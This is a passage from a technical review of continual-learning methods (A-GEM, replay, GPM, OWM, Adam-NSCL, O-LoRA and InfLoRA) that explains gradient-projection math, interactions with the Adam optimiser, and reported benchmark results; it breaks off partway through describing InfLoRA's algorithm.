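A-GEM's averaging matters when the aim is to protect one behaviour among many. Suppose the memory covers a hundred behaviours, including refusing dangerous requests. A-GEM accepts any update whose benefits to the other ninety-nine outweigh the harm to refusals. Behaviours with large gradients dominate the average, so a well-learned behaviour, whose gradient is small, contributes little until it begins to degrade.

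Random sampling adds to the problem. By the end of Chaudhry and colleagues' digit experiment, the memory held 4,000 images from 16 earlier tasks, so a batch of 256 contained about 16 from each. A behaviour with only a few stored examples would be missing from many batches. A specific behaviour that must survive should therefore have its own constraint, with a gradient computed only from its own examples.

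### A-GEM's accuracy and cost

Chaudhry and colleagues tested A-GEM on four sequences of 20 tasks. They used the first three tasks of each sequence to choose settings such as the learning rate, then trained on the other 17 in a single pass over the data. The table covers two of these sequences, permuted MNIST with 250 stored digits per task, and CIFAR-100 photographs in groups of five classes with 65 stored photographs per task. Forgetting is the drop, in percentage points, from an old task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over tasks.

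| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: forgetting | Digits: training time | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: forgetting | Photographs: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 95.3 | – | – | 68.3 | – | – |
| GEM | 89.5 | 6 | 3,442 s | 61.2 | 6 | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1 | 6 | 477 s | 62.3 | 7 | 449 s |
| EWC | 68.3 | 29 | 403 s | 42.4 | 26 | 250 s |
| Plain SGD | 47.9 | 51 | 186 s | 42.9 | 25 | 105 s |

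A-GEM was about as accurate as GEM and trained much faster. Chaudhry and colleagues describe it as about 100 times faster, but the training times they report show that it was 7 times faster on digits and 12 times faster on photographs. They also show in a separate experiment that EWC needs several passes over the data and a larger network to work well, so the comparison with EWC is less fair. On a sequence of animal photographs, A-GEM reached 44 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for joint training.

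They also measured the worst forgetting on any single task. On the stored photographs, it was 15 points for A-GEM and 5 for GEM, as the worked example would suggest. On unseen test photographs, it was 15 for A-GEM and 14 for GEM. GEM's separate constraints protected the examples in memory but gave little protection to other examples of the same tasks.

Another way to reduce GEM's computation is to check one randomly chosen old task at each step. This did worse than averaging, with 56.2 percent accuracy on the photographs and 12 points of forgetting.

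### Training on the stored examples

GEM and A-GEM already store old examples, so the network could simply train on them, a method called replay. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato dismissed replay because they expected the network to overfit such a small memory. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) tested it in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* and found that it beat A-GEM. With 13 stored photographs per class, replay reached 68.5 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 63.1 percent for A-GEM, and took about half as long to train.

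The network memorised the stored examples, but the new data kept it from overfitting badly. In a test with two rotated-digit tasks and ten stored images, training on the stored images alone cut accuracy on the old task from 85 to 40 percent. Training on them together with the new task gave better accuracy on the old task than training on the new task alone. The comparison may put A-GEM at a slight disadvantage, because it drew only 10 stored examples per step, compared with 128 or more in the 2018 experiments.

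In *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out that both GEM and A-GEM take a weighted sum of the new gradient and the memory gradients, with the weight on the new gradient fixed at 1. When there is no conflict, the weight on the memory gradients is zero and the network learns nothing from the memory, which may be why replay does better. Guo and colleagues instead rotate the new gradient towards the memory gradient by an angle that depends on the two current losses. This raised accuracy from 89.1 percent with A-GEM to 91.2 percent on permuted digits, and from 62.3 to 66.1 percent on photographs.

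### GEM constraints inside LoRA

Two studies from 2026 apply these constraints to LoRA adapters, the small trainable matrices that many people use to fine-tune language models. GEM needs one gradient per old task, and adapter gradients are far smaller than gradients for the whole model. The constraints also keep their meaning. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the full weights with respect to the adapter weights $\phi$, a small adapter change $\Delta\phi$ moves the full weights by $J\Delta\phi$, and

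$$g_k\cdot(J\Delta\phi) = (J^\top g_k)\cdot\Delta\phi.$$

The vector $J^\top g_k$ is the old task's gradient with respect to the adapter, so checking the adapter alone gives the same first-order answer.

In *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA*, Tekmen, Yin and Tong (2026) introduced I-GEM, which replaces GEM's exact solver with three steps of gradient descent on the dual and sets any negative multiplier to zero after each step. They trained GPT-2, with 355 million weights, on three news-classification tasks that differed in how common each topic was.

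| Method | Average accuracy (five runs) | BWT | Time per projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 77.5 ± 3.3 | −10.4 | 1.96 s |
| I-GEM | 77.4 ± 3.3 | −11.0 | 0.0022 s |
| A-GEM | 76.0 ± 1.8 | −10.3 | 0.0002 s |

The time saving over GEM is large and convincing. The accuracy gain over A-GEM is smaller than the spread between runs, although Tekmen and colleagues present it as decisive, and all three methods showed similar forgetting. With three tasks there are never more than two constraints, so averaging them loses little information.

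Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, ran a harder test on Mistral, a model with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it to label the sentiment of texts with codes, then checked whether it still gave the answers it had got right before. They compared one averaged constraint with separate constraints for different groups of old behaviour. They applied each type both to the gradient before the Adam optimiser rescaled it and, in separate tests, to Adam's finished update. The table gives percentages averaged over eight runs.

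| Method | Old answers kept (23 prompts) | Old answers kept (120 other prompts, stricter scoring) | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.4 | 3.7 | 92.4 |
| Averaged, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
| Separate, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Averaged, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| Separate, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 | 93.6 |
| Replay | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |

When applied before Adam, separate constraints preserved many more old answers than the averaged constraint on the larger set of prompts, but scored three points lower on the new task. On the small set, using separate constraints made no difference. Replay did about as well as the best constraint without the drop on the new task.

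Projecting the finished Adam update protected far less well than projecting the gradient before Adam, which is surprising because Adam can undo a projection that comes before it. Part of the explanation may be that a first-order constraint does not account for curvature. Suppose the old loss is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, whose gradient is $w$ itself. A step perpendicular to $w$ and a tenth of its length satisfies the constraint exactly but multiplies the loss by 1.01. After 128 such steps, the number of updates in these runs, the loss is 3.6 times as large, even if the gradient is recomputed at every step. Projecting before Adam adds some of the old gradient to the update, and Adam may amplify that into a step that lowers the old loss. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

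They also trained Mistral on news topics, then sentiment, then information extraction. BWT was −21.9 points without protection, −15.6 with a GEM-style method and −1.2 with replay. The GEM-style method raised final accuracy on news from 55 to 69 percent but did not improve it on sentiment. This comparison had only two runs per method.

### Selective gradient projection

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, combine OGD's stored gradients with a test for when to project. Their method, SFAO, compares the new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and takes the highest cosine similarity, $s$. With $P$ the projection onto the span of the stored gradients, each layer's update is

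$$\tilde g = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } s>\lambda_{\text{accept}},\\ g-Pg & \text{if } \lambda_{\text{proj}}<s\le\lambda_{\text{accept}},\\ 0 & \text{if } s\le\lambda_{\text{proj}}.\end{cases}$$

A high maximum similarity does not rule out conflicts with other gradients in the sample, so Singh and colleagues are wrong to argue that an accepted update is safe for all of them. With the stored gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$ from before, a new gradient of $(-1,3)$ has a similarity of 0.95 to the second. With a threshold of 0.9, which is within the range they tried, the test accepts the update, although it raises the loss on task 1. The test can therefore miss a conflict with a single task, as A-GEM's average can.

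The results depend heavily on the benchmark. Averaged over tasks, SFAO scored 80.5 percent when each task had two classes of digits, compared with 68.0 for OGD and 75.7 for plain SGD. On three permuted-digit tasks it scored 79.4, slightly below OGD at 80.1 and plain SGD at 80.3. On ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, it scored 26.3, compared with 20.9 for OGD. Synaptic intelligence, a penalty method similar to EWC, scored 97.0 on the first digit benchmark and 94.3 on the second.

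SFAO's clearer advantage is memory. On the permuted digits, it used 155 megabytes, compared with 4,367 for OGD. Much of the saving comes from SFAO's cap of 200 stored gradients, which OGD could also adopt. On CIFAR-100, where Singh and colleagues did cap OGD's storage, SFAO used slightly more memory than OGD.

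## How gradient projection memory protects each layer's inputs

Gradient projection memory (GPM), which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a few directions for each layer that capture most of the layer's inputs on old data. It then keeps later updates to that layer perpendicular to those directions. This works because a layer's gradient always lies in the span of its inputs. Unlike orthogonal gradient descent, GPM doesn't store vectors with one entry for every weight in the network, and unlike GEM and A-GEM, it doesn't need old examples throughout training.

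### Gradients lie in the span of the inputs

Take one layer before its nonlinear function, $z = Wx$, and let $\delta_i = \partial L/\partial z_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to output $i$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $z_i$, and raising it by one unit raises $z_i$ by $x_j$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta\,x^\top.$$

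Each row of the gradient is the input $x$ times one entry of the error vector $\delta$. For a single layer with a squared-error loss, $\delta$ is the output minus the target. In a deeper network, $\delta$ also depends on the later layers, but each row is still a multiple of $x$. The gradient for a batch is the sum of the gradients for its examples, so each of its rows is a linear combination of the batch's inputs.

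Suppose the three-weight model from earlier gets a second output. On the new input $b=(1,0,1)$, with errors of −2 and 1, the gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}-2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An update $\Delta W$ changes the outputs on the old input $a=(1,1,0)$ by $\Delta W a$, which is zero only if every row of $\Delta W$ is perpendicular to $a$. Subtracting each row's component along $a$ leaves

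$$G' = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 1 & -2\\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

and a step of any size along $G'$ preserves both old outputs. For many old inputs, let the columns of $M$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The projected gradient is then

$$G' = G - G M M^\top.$$

The same derivation covers convolutional layers, where each input is an image patch under the filter, and the linear layers of a language model, where each input is a token's activation vector.

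GPM's protection is stricter than OGD's. When OGD stores one gradient per example, each gradient fixes one output of the network and removes one dimension from the allowed updates to the full set of weights. GPM fixes every output of every layer, so each direction stored for a layer with 100 outputs removes 100 dimensions from that layer's allowed updates. But the stored vector has only as many entries as the layer has inputs.

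### From one layer to the whole network

Suppose that every layer's update satisfies $\Delta W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} = 0$ for an old example. The first layer receives the raw data, which training cannot change, so

$$(W_1 + \Delta W_1)\,h_0 = W_1 h_0.$$

The nonlinear function then produces the same $h_1$ as before, so the second layer receives the same input, and so on up to the network's output. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves this for networks of any depth. The operations between the linear layers can be anything that stays fixed during training.

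The equation has no higher-order terms, so it holds for large steps as well as small ones. The stored directions also stay up to date because the old activations never change. Saha and colleagues trained GPM on permuted digits at a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the rate they used for OGD.

When OGD let the weights of the two-weight model with output $w_1w_2$ move along $(1,-1)$, the output drifted. GPM would prevent this drift, but it would also stop the model from learning anything new. It would treat the model as two layers, the first with input 1 and the second with input $w_1$. Each layer has only one input direction, so protecting that direction freezes the layer's only weight.

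### OWM and Adam-NSCL

The principle is older than GPM. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, used it in orthogonal weights modification (OWM). With a layer's old inputs as the columns of a matrix $A$, OWM multiplies each update by

$$P = I - A\,(A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^\top,$$

where the small constant $\alpha$ keeps the matrix inversion stable. It also makes the projection approximate. Along a direction with singular value $\sigma$, a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma^2+\alpha)$ of the update gets through. With $\alpha=1$, that is 1.6 percent where $\sigma^2=60$ but a third where $\sigma^2=2$.

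OWM updates $P$ recursively from the mean input of each batch instead of storing $A$. This takes little computation but can miss directions. If a batch consists of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the mean is $(1,0)$, and the direction that distinguishes the two inputs is not protected.

Zeng and colleagues used OWM to train a classifier on top of a frozen image network, one class at a time, on the 1,000 classes of the photograph dataset ImageNet. OWM reached 75.2 percent accuracy, compared with 78.3 percent for training on all the classes together and 4.3 percent for plain SGD in sequence. The frozen network made this easier because the classifier's inputs could not drift. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) later reported a problem in OWM's derivation and proposed a correction that raised accuracy.

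Wang and colleagues published their method, Adam-NSCL, in the same year as GPM. For each layer it keeps the average of $xx^\top$ over all $N$ old inputs, a matrix $C$ known as the uncentred covariance. For any direction $v$,

$$v^\top C v = \frac1N\sum_x (x\cdot v)^2,$$

so $Cv=0$ exactly when $v$ is perpendicular to every old input. The size of $C$ depends only on the width of the layer, not on the number of tasks or examples, and a weighted average merges each new task into it. AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in language models, relies on the same kind of null space.

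Real activations produce few singular values of exactly zero, so Adam-NSCL treats a direction as free if its singular value is at most $a$ times the smallest one, with $a$ set to 10 or 30 in the main experiments. This cut-off depends on the smallest singular value, which may be mostly noise. GPM's cut-off is easier to interpret because it is a share of the total.

### The GPM algorithm

1. Train on task 1 without restrictions.
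2. Run a random sample of the training examples through the network. For each layer, collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix $R_1$. Saha and colleagues used 100 to 300 examples per task.
3. Apply SVD to $R_1$ and keep the smallest number $k$ of top directions that satisfies
$$\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \epsilon\sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$
where $\epsilon$ is the energy threshold. Store these directions as the columns of $M$.
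4. On task 2, replace each layer's gradient $G$ with $G-GMM^\top$ before taking the step.
5. After task 2, collect a new matrix $R_2$ and subtract what the stored directions already cover: $\hat R_2 = R_2 - MM^\top R_2$.
6. Apply SVD to $\hat R_2$, giving singular values $\hat\sigma_i$, and add the fewest new directions that satisfy
$$\|MM^\top R_2\|^2 + \sum_{i\le k}\hat\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \epsilon\,\|R_2\|^2.$$
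Then go on to task 3.

The threshold refers to the energy $\|R\|^2$, which is the sum of the squared entries of $R$ and equals the sum of its squared singular values.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.95$ and the inputs to a layer on task 1 have squared singular values of 60, 30, 8 and 2. The top two directions hold 90 percent of the energy and the top three hold 98 percent, so GPM keeps three. On task 2, the total energy is again 100, and the stored directions account for 70 of it. The remaining 30 is split across directions with squared singular values of 20, 6 and 4.

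| | Already covered | Energy of the new directions | Running total | Directions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0 | 60, 30, 8, 2 | 60, 90, 98 | 3 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 20, 6, 4 | 90, 96 | 2 |

GPM now protects five directions in this layer. Without the subtraction in step 5, the new directions would overlap with the stored ones, and the projection would subtract the overlap twice. OGD solves the same problem with Gram-Schmidt. The protected subspace never shrinks, so a long enough sequence of varied tasks saturates the layer.

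The right threshold varies with the layer. In the permuted-digit network, Saha and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 for the first layer, which holds 87 percent of the weights, to leave room for learning. They used 0.99 for the other layers. On CIFAR-100 they started at 0.97 and raised the threshold by 0.003 with each task.

### Accuracy on digits and photographs

The digit experiment used ten permuted MNIST tasks, which shared one output layer. The table gives averages over five runs, with BWT in percentage points.

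| Method | Accuracy, five passes | BWT, five passes | Training time, five passes | Accuracy, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.70 | – | – | 95.21 |
| GPM | 93.91 | −3 | 245 s | 91.74 |
| OWM | 90.71 | −1 | 396 s | 90.55 |
| EWC | 89.97 | −4 | 645 s | 88.27 |
| Replay | 87.24 | −11 | 259 s | 90.63 |
| A-GEM | 83.56 | −14 | 445 s | 87.80 |
| GEM | 83.38 | −15 | 1,639 s | 88.65 |
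| OGD | 82.56 | −14 | 1,658 s | 85.18 |

OWM forgot slightly less than GPM but learned less. GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD. Its lead over replay is less secure, at almost seven points after five passes over each task but only about one point after a single pass. Longer training helped GPM but hurt replay, GEM, A-GEM and OGD. Such comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. EWC reached 88 percent here in one pass, compared with 68 percent in Chaudhry and colleagues' single-pass test on 17 permuted tasks.

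Saha and colleagues tested the method on photographs by splitting CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, into 20. Each task had its own output layer, and they told the model which one to use during testing. HAT, a strong competing method, learns which units each task needs and limits later changes to those units.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: BWT | miniImageNet: accuracy | miniImageNet: BWT |
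|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 79.58 | – | 69.46 | – |
| GPM | 72.48 | 0 | 60.41 | 0 |
| HAT | 72.06 | 0 | 59.78 | −3 |
| Replay | 71.73 | −6 | 58.94 | −7 |
| EWC | 68.80 | −2 | 52.01 | −12 |
| A-GEM | 63.98 | −15 | 57.24 | −12 |
| OWM | 50.94 | −30 | – | – |

GPM's accuracy is hardly distinguishable from HAT's, given a spread of about half a point between runs. The clearer result is that GPM eliminated forgetting on both benchmarks. It still finished seven to nine points below joint training, so it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning*, similarly found that on permuted digits GPM kept old tasks better than replay but learned new ones less well. Several later methods relax GPM's constraint for this reason.

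Different settings probably explain much of OWM's poor result of 50.94 percent, so it is weak evidence for Saha and colleagues' claim that OWM scales poorly to convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and trained ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, on them. OWM reached 68.89 percent with a BWT of −1.9, and Adam-NSCL reached 73.77 percent with a BWT of −1.6.

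GPM did worse when the network had to work without knowing the task. In this test, the network learned the ten digits one at a time and then had to choose among all of them. GPM reached 70.67 percent with a BWT of −26. The best replay method, which generates imitations of old digits, reached 81.80 percent with a BWT of −15, although an earlier method of the same type reached only 59.60 percent. EWC scored 10 percent, no better than guessing. A small change to old outputs presumably does more harm here because the network must distinguish each old digit from every later one, not just from the classes in its own task. Saha and colleagues concluded that good results in this setting require some replay.

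### Discarded directions and unsampled inputs

The layer-by-layer proof assumes that the protected subspace contains every old input in full. A threshold of 0.95 violates this assumption by design, and the energy left out can understate the damage. An update of a given size along a direction changes the layer's old outputs in proportion to the direction's singular value $\sigma$, while the direction's energy is proportional to $\sigma^2$. In the worked example, the discarded direction on task 1 held 2 percent of the energy and the strongest held 60 percent, so an update along the discarded direction has $\sqrt{2/60}$, or 18 percent, of the effect of an equal update along the strongest.

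These errors also pass from layer to layer. A small change in one layer's output on old data alters the next layer's input, which may then have a component outside the subspace stored for that layer.

Adam-NSCL's projection strictly avoids interference with old features only if the null space is exact, so *LibContinual* (2025) overstates the protection when it omits that condition. On 25 tasks from Tiny ImageNet, Wang and colleagues loosened the approximation by raising $a$ from 10 to 50, which lowered BWT from −6.1 to −11.6 points. Average accuracy rose from 58.3 to 59.1 percent at $a=20$ and then fell to 57.1, so a slightly looser approximation improved learning enough to outweigh the added forgetting. Saha and colleagues found that tightening GPM's constraint on CIFAR-100 by raising its threshold reduced forgetting and improved accuracy. The two results are compatible if the best setting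 is tight but not the tightest possible.

Because the threshold applies to the total energy over the whole task, it can also miss a minority of inputs. Suppose 300 sampled inputs have equal length and three of them lie along a direction of their own. That direction holds 1 percent of the energy, so a threshold of 0.95 may discard it and leave those three inputs unprotected. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this objection to GPM in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning* and compute the directions separately for each class. Their method improved on earlier CIFAR-100 results by 2 percent, but it also added a new training loss, so separate directions may not account for the whole gain.

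The sample may miss rare inputs. If one training example in a thousand shows a particular behaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing no such examples. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running all of each task's training data through the network once to compute the covariance. This is practical for small datasets, but it doesn't help with inputs absent from the training data.

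### Biases and normalisation layers

Some trainable parameters, such as biases, have no input direction to avoid. A bias adds a constant to a layer's output, so it can be treated as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Every old example has this input, so protecting it would freeze the bias. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases.

Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the data, raises a similar problem. It turns each activation into a normalised value $\hat x$ and outputs $\gamma\hat x+\beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trainable. A change $\Delta\gamma$ changes the old output by $\Delta\gamma\,\hat x$, which is zero only if $\hat x$ is zero. The averages also drift if the layer keeps updating them on new data. Saha and colleagues learned the normalisation parameters on the first task and reused them for all the others. Wang and colleagues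 put an EWC penalty on them, which discourages changes without preventing them.

### Projecting the optimiser's finished update

Saha and colleagues trained with plain SGD, whose step is the gradient times a fixed number, so projecting the gradient has the same effect as projecting the step. The choice matters with Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and moves each weight in proportion to $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$. Because this scales each weight's update differently, the step can have a component in the protected subspace even when the gradient has none.

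Suppose the protected input is $a=(1,2)$ and the projected gradient is $(2,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $a$. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets $(1,-1)$. Since

$$(1,2)\cdot(1,-1) = -1,$$

the step $-\eta\,(1,-1)$ raises the old output by $\eta$. If the gradient keeps the same signs, a thousand steps with $\eta=0.001$ raise it by 1. Projecting Adam's step instead gives $(1.2,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $a$ again.

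*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives a general bound for this leakage. Put the scaling factors on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and let $\bar d$ be their average. If $a\cdot m=0$, then

$$|a\cdot Dm| = |a\cdot(D-\bar d I)m| \le \|a\|\,\|m\|\,\max_i|d_i-\bar d|.$$

The leakage is zero if Adam scales all the weights equally, and it can grow as the scaling becomes more uneven. In the example, the factors are $\tfrac12$ and 1, so the bound is 1.25, while the actual leakage is 1.

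*Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out that an average of projected gradients over time stays in the permitted space as long as the projection is fixed. However, an average carried over from the previous task may contain directions that are now forbidden.

AdamW, the usual variant for language models, adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This changes old outputs even when the gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps multiply the weights by $0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.90$, so the layer's old outputs shrink by almost 10 percent.

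Passing GPM's projected gradients to Adam can undo much of the protection, though the damage varies in practice. In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, Saha and Roy (2023) trained a network this way on three Atari games in sequence, and it forgot each game as it learned the next, much as it did with no protection. They then projected Adam's output instead and used this version in their main experiment with six games, where the network largely retained the earlier games.

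Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured the leakage directly in a language model with half a billion parameters in *Towards Continual Learning*. They protected directions in the pretrained weights instead of old inputs, but Adam's scaling causes the same problem either way. They trained the model for 60 steps on eight examples, which it learned almost perfectly in every case, and then measured its loss on unrelated sentences.

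| What they projected | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the finished update | 0% | 3.28 |
| The finished update | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting only the gradient prevented most of the damage, even though most of the weight change still leaked. Projecting both the gradient and the finished update stopped the leakage but did more damage, probably because Adam received only the small projected gradient and scaled it up before the second projection. Leakage is therefore an incomplete measure of harm, because large movements in the permitted directions can also do damage. The training task was very small, but projecting only the finished update had a large advantage.

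In *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) also got better results from correcting the update AdamW produces than from correcting the gradient, in models that link images and text. An earlier version of the paper projected the gradient before passing it to AdamW. That version didn't claim exact preservation, but its method remained effective with weight decay switched on, so the order doesn't always determine whether projection works.

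These results seem to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that GEM-style constraints protected old answers far better when applied before Adam than after it. But a GEM constraint limits the old loss only to first order, so a finished step can satisfy it and still increase that loss through curvature. The condition $\Delta W x=0$ has no such error for the inputs it covers, and enforcing it on the finished step ensures that it holds. For GPM, the safe procedure is to compute the whole change to each weight matrix, including momentum and weight decay, and then project it.

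As with OGD, the cost of projecting last is that the step may no longer lower the new loss. Suppose $a=(1,2)$ is protected and the new gradient is $(1,3)$. Adam's first step direction is $(1,1)$, and its projection is $(0.4,-0.2)$. A small step against this direction changes the new loss by

$$-\eta\,(0.4\times 1 - 0.2\times 3) = +0.2\,\eta,$$

so the loss rises. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that projected updates lower the loss, but it treats Adam's proposed update as if it were the gradient and so doesn't rule out this case. In their experiments, the training loss did fall on each new task.

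## How orthogonal LoRA separates tasks

Gradient projection memory constrains how whole weight matrices are updated. Orthogonal LoRA instead gives each task its own LoRA adapter and is designed to keep the adapters in perpendicular subspaces. How well this protects old tasks depends on whether a new adapter is perpendicular to the old adapters or to the old inputs.

### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and learned the change to it as a product of two thin matrices:

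$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

For an adapter of rank $r$, $A$ has $r$ rows, each as long as the input, and $B$ has $r$ columns, each as long as the output. $A$ measures the input along $r$ directions, and $B$ converts those $r$ numbers into a change in the output. Training starts with $A$ random and $B$ zero, so at first the adapter doesn't change the output.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for matrices 12,288 wide. At rank 4, the saved adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training keeps the adapter from slowing the model down.

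Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. With one adapter per task and a reliable way to pick the right one for each input, nothing is forgotten. The difficulty arises when a single model must handle every task without knowing which task an input belongs to. The usual solution is to keep all the adapters active and add up their outputs:

$$h = W_0x + \sum_i B_iA_ix.$$

### The O-LoRA penalty

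Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced O-LoRA for this setting. It trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones, and adds a penalty for overlap to the new task's loss $L_t$:

$$L_t + \lambda\sum_{i<t}\|B_i^\top B_t\|_F^2.$$

Each entry of $B_i^\top B_t$ is the inner product of an old column and a new one. The penalty sums the squares of these entries, so it is zero when every new column is perpendicular to every old one.

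Instead of storing gradients as OGD does, O-LoRA relies on the hypothesis that the old adapters already record the important gradient directions. There is some basis for this. With $\delta$ as the layer's error vector, the adapter's gradients are

$$\nabla_B L = \delta\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^\top\delta\,x^\top.$$

Under plain SGD, the columns of $B$ are linear combinations of the task's error vectors, and training adds linear combinations of the task's inputs to the rows of $A$. But the adapter has only $r$ directions to summarise the task, and the rows of $A$ also keep their random starting values.

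The original experiments used T5-large, a language model with 770 million weights, on sequences of four and fifteen text tasks. The table gives average accuracy after training on the last task, across three task orders.

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| Separate adapters, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
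| Separate model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement over a single adapter came from freezing the old adapters. The penalty then added 9.4 points on four tasks and 8.4 on fifteen. Replay did worse than separate adapters with no protection, so it was probably a weak baseline. The fifteen-task runs also used different values of $\lambda$ for different tasks, some as low as 0.02 and others as high as 5. Someone training on an unknown sequence of tasks couldn't choose these values in advance.

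O-LoRA also preserved some general knowledge. A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, before Wang and colleagues trained it on the four-task sequence. Afterward, it scored 33.6 percent with O-LoRA, 28.6 percent with separate adapters and no penalty, and 23.3 percent with a single adapter, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

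### A penalty is softer than a projection

A penalty adds to the loss when an update has a component in the protected subspace, but it doesn't remove that component as a projection would, so training keeps some of it whenever doing so lowers the new task's loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

Suppose an old adapter has one column of length one, and let $c$ be the new column's component along it. If the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(c-1)^2$, O-LoRA minimises

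$$\tfrac12(c-1)^2+\lambda c^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+2\lambda}.$$

Half the overlap remains with $\lambda=0.5$, the value used in the four-task experiments, and 9 percent remains with $\lambda=5$. A projection would set $c$ to zero even if the new task needed it. The softer rule can be useful when two tasks benefit from the same direction, but it gives no guarantee about the old task.

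The penalty also depends on the relative scale of the adapter's two factors. Dividing $B_t$ by 10 and multiplying $A_t$ by 10 leaves the product $B_tA_t$ unchanged but reduces the penalty by a factor of 100. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the adapters more orthogonal.

### Old inputs can still activate a new adapter

Even perfectly orthogonal adapters can change the layer's outputs on old inputs. An old input $x$ passes through every active adapter, so a new one changes the output by $B_tA_tx$. This change is zero for every $B_t$ only if $A_tx=0$, which making the columns of $B_t$ perpendicular to those of earlier adapters doesn't ensure. If $B_1=(1,0)^\top$ and $B_2=(0,1)^\top$, the new adapter doesn't change the first coordinate of the output but can change the second.

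Some versions of O-LoRA, including the one that O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, penalise overlap between the $A$ matrices instead. This penalty applies to the input side, but it still compares the new adapter with old adapters, not with old inputs.

Take the old input $a=(1,1,0)$ from the three-weight example, and suppose the old adapter has the single row $A_1=(1,0,0)$. The table shows three possible rows for a new adapter.

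| New row $A_2$ | Inner product with $A_1$ | Response to old input, $A_2a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,1,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,-1,0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | 0 | 0 |

The penalty permits $(0,1,0)$ even though it responds to the old input, and discourages $(1,-1,0)$ even though it does not. The penalty also does not protect what the pretrained matrix $W_0$ already does. A method called OPLoRA tries to do so by preserving the largest singular directions of $W_0$.

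### How InfLoRA chooses the adapter's input side

Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, solved this problem by choosing $A_t$ before training and then freezing it, so that only $B_t$ learns. A gradient step on $B_t$ changes the full weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta\,(A_tx)^\top A_t = -\eta\,\delta\,x^\top A_t^\top A_t.$$

If the rows of $A_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $A_t^\top A_t$ projects onto their span. Training $B_t$ is then equivalent to training the full matrix with its updates confined to that span.

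InfLoRA chooses the span as follows:

1. Collect the layer's inputs on the new task as the columns of a matrix $H_t$.
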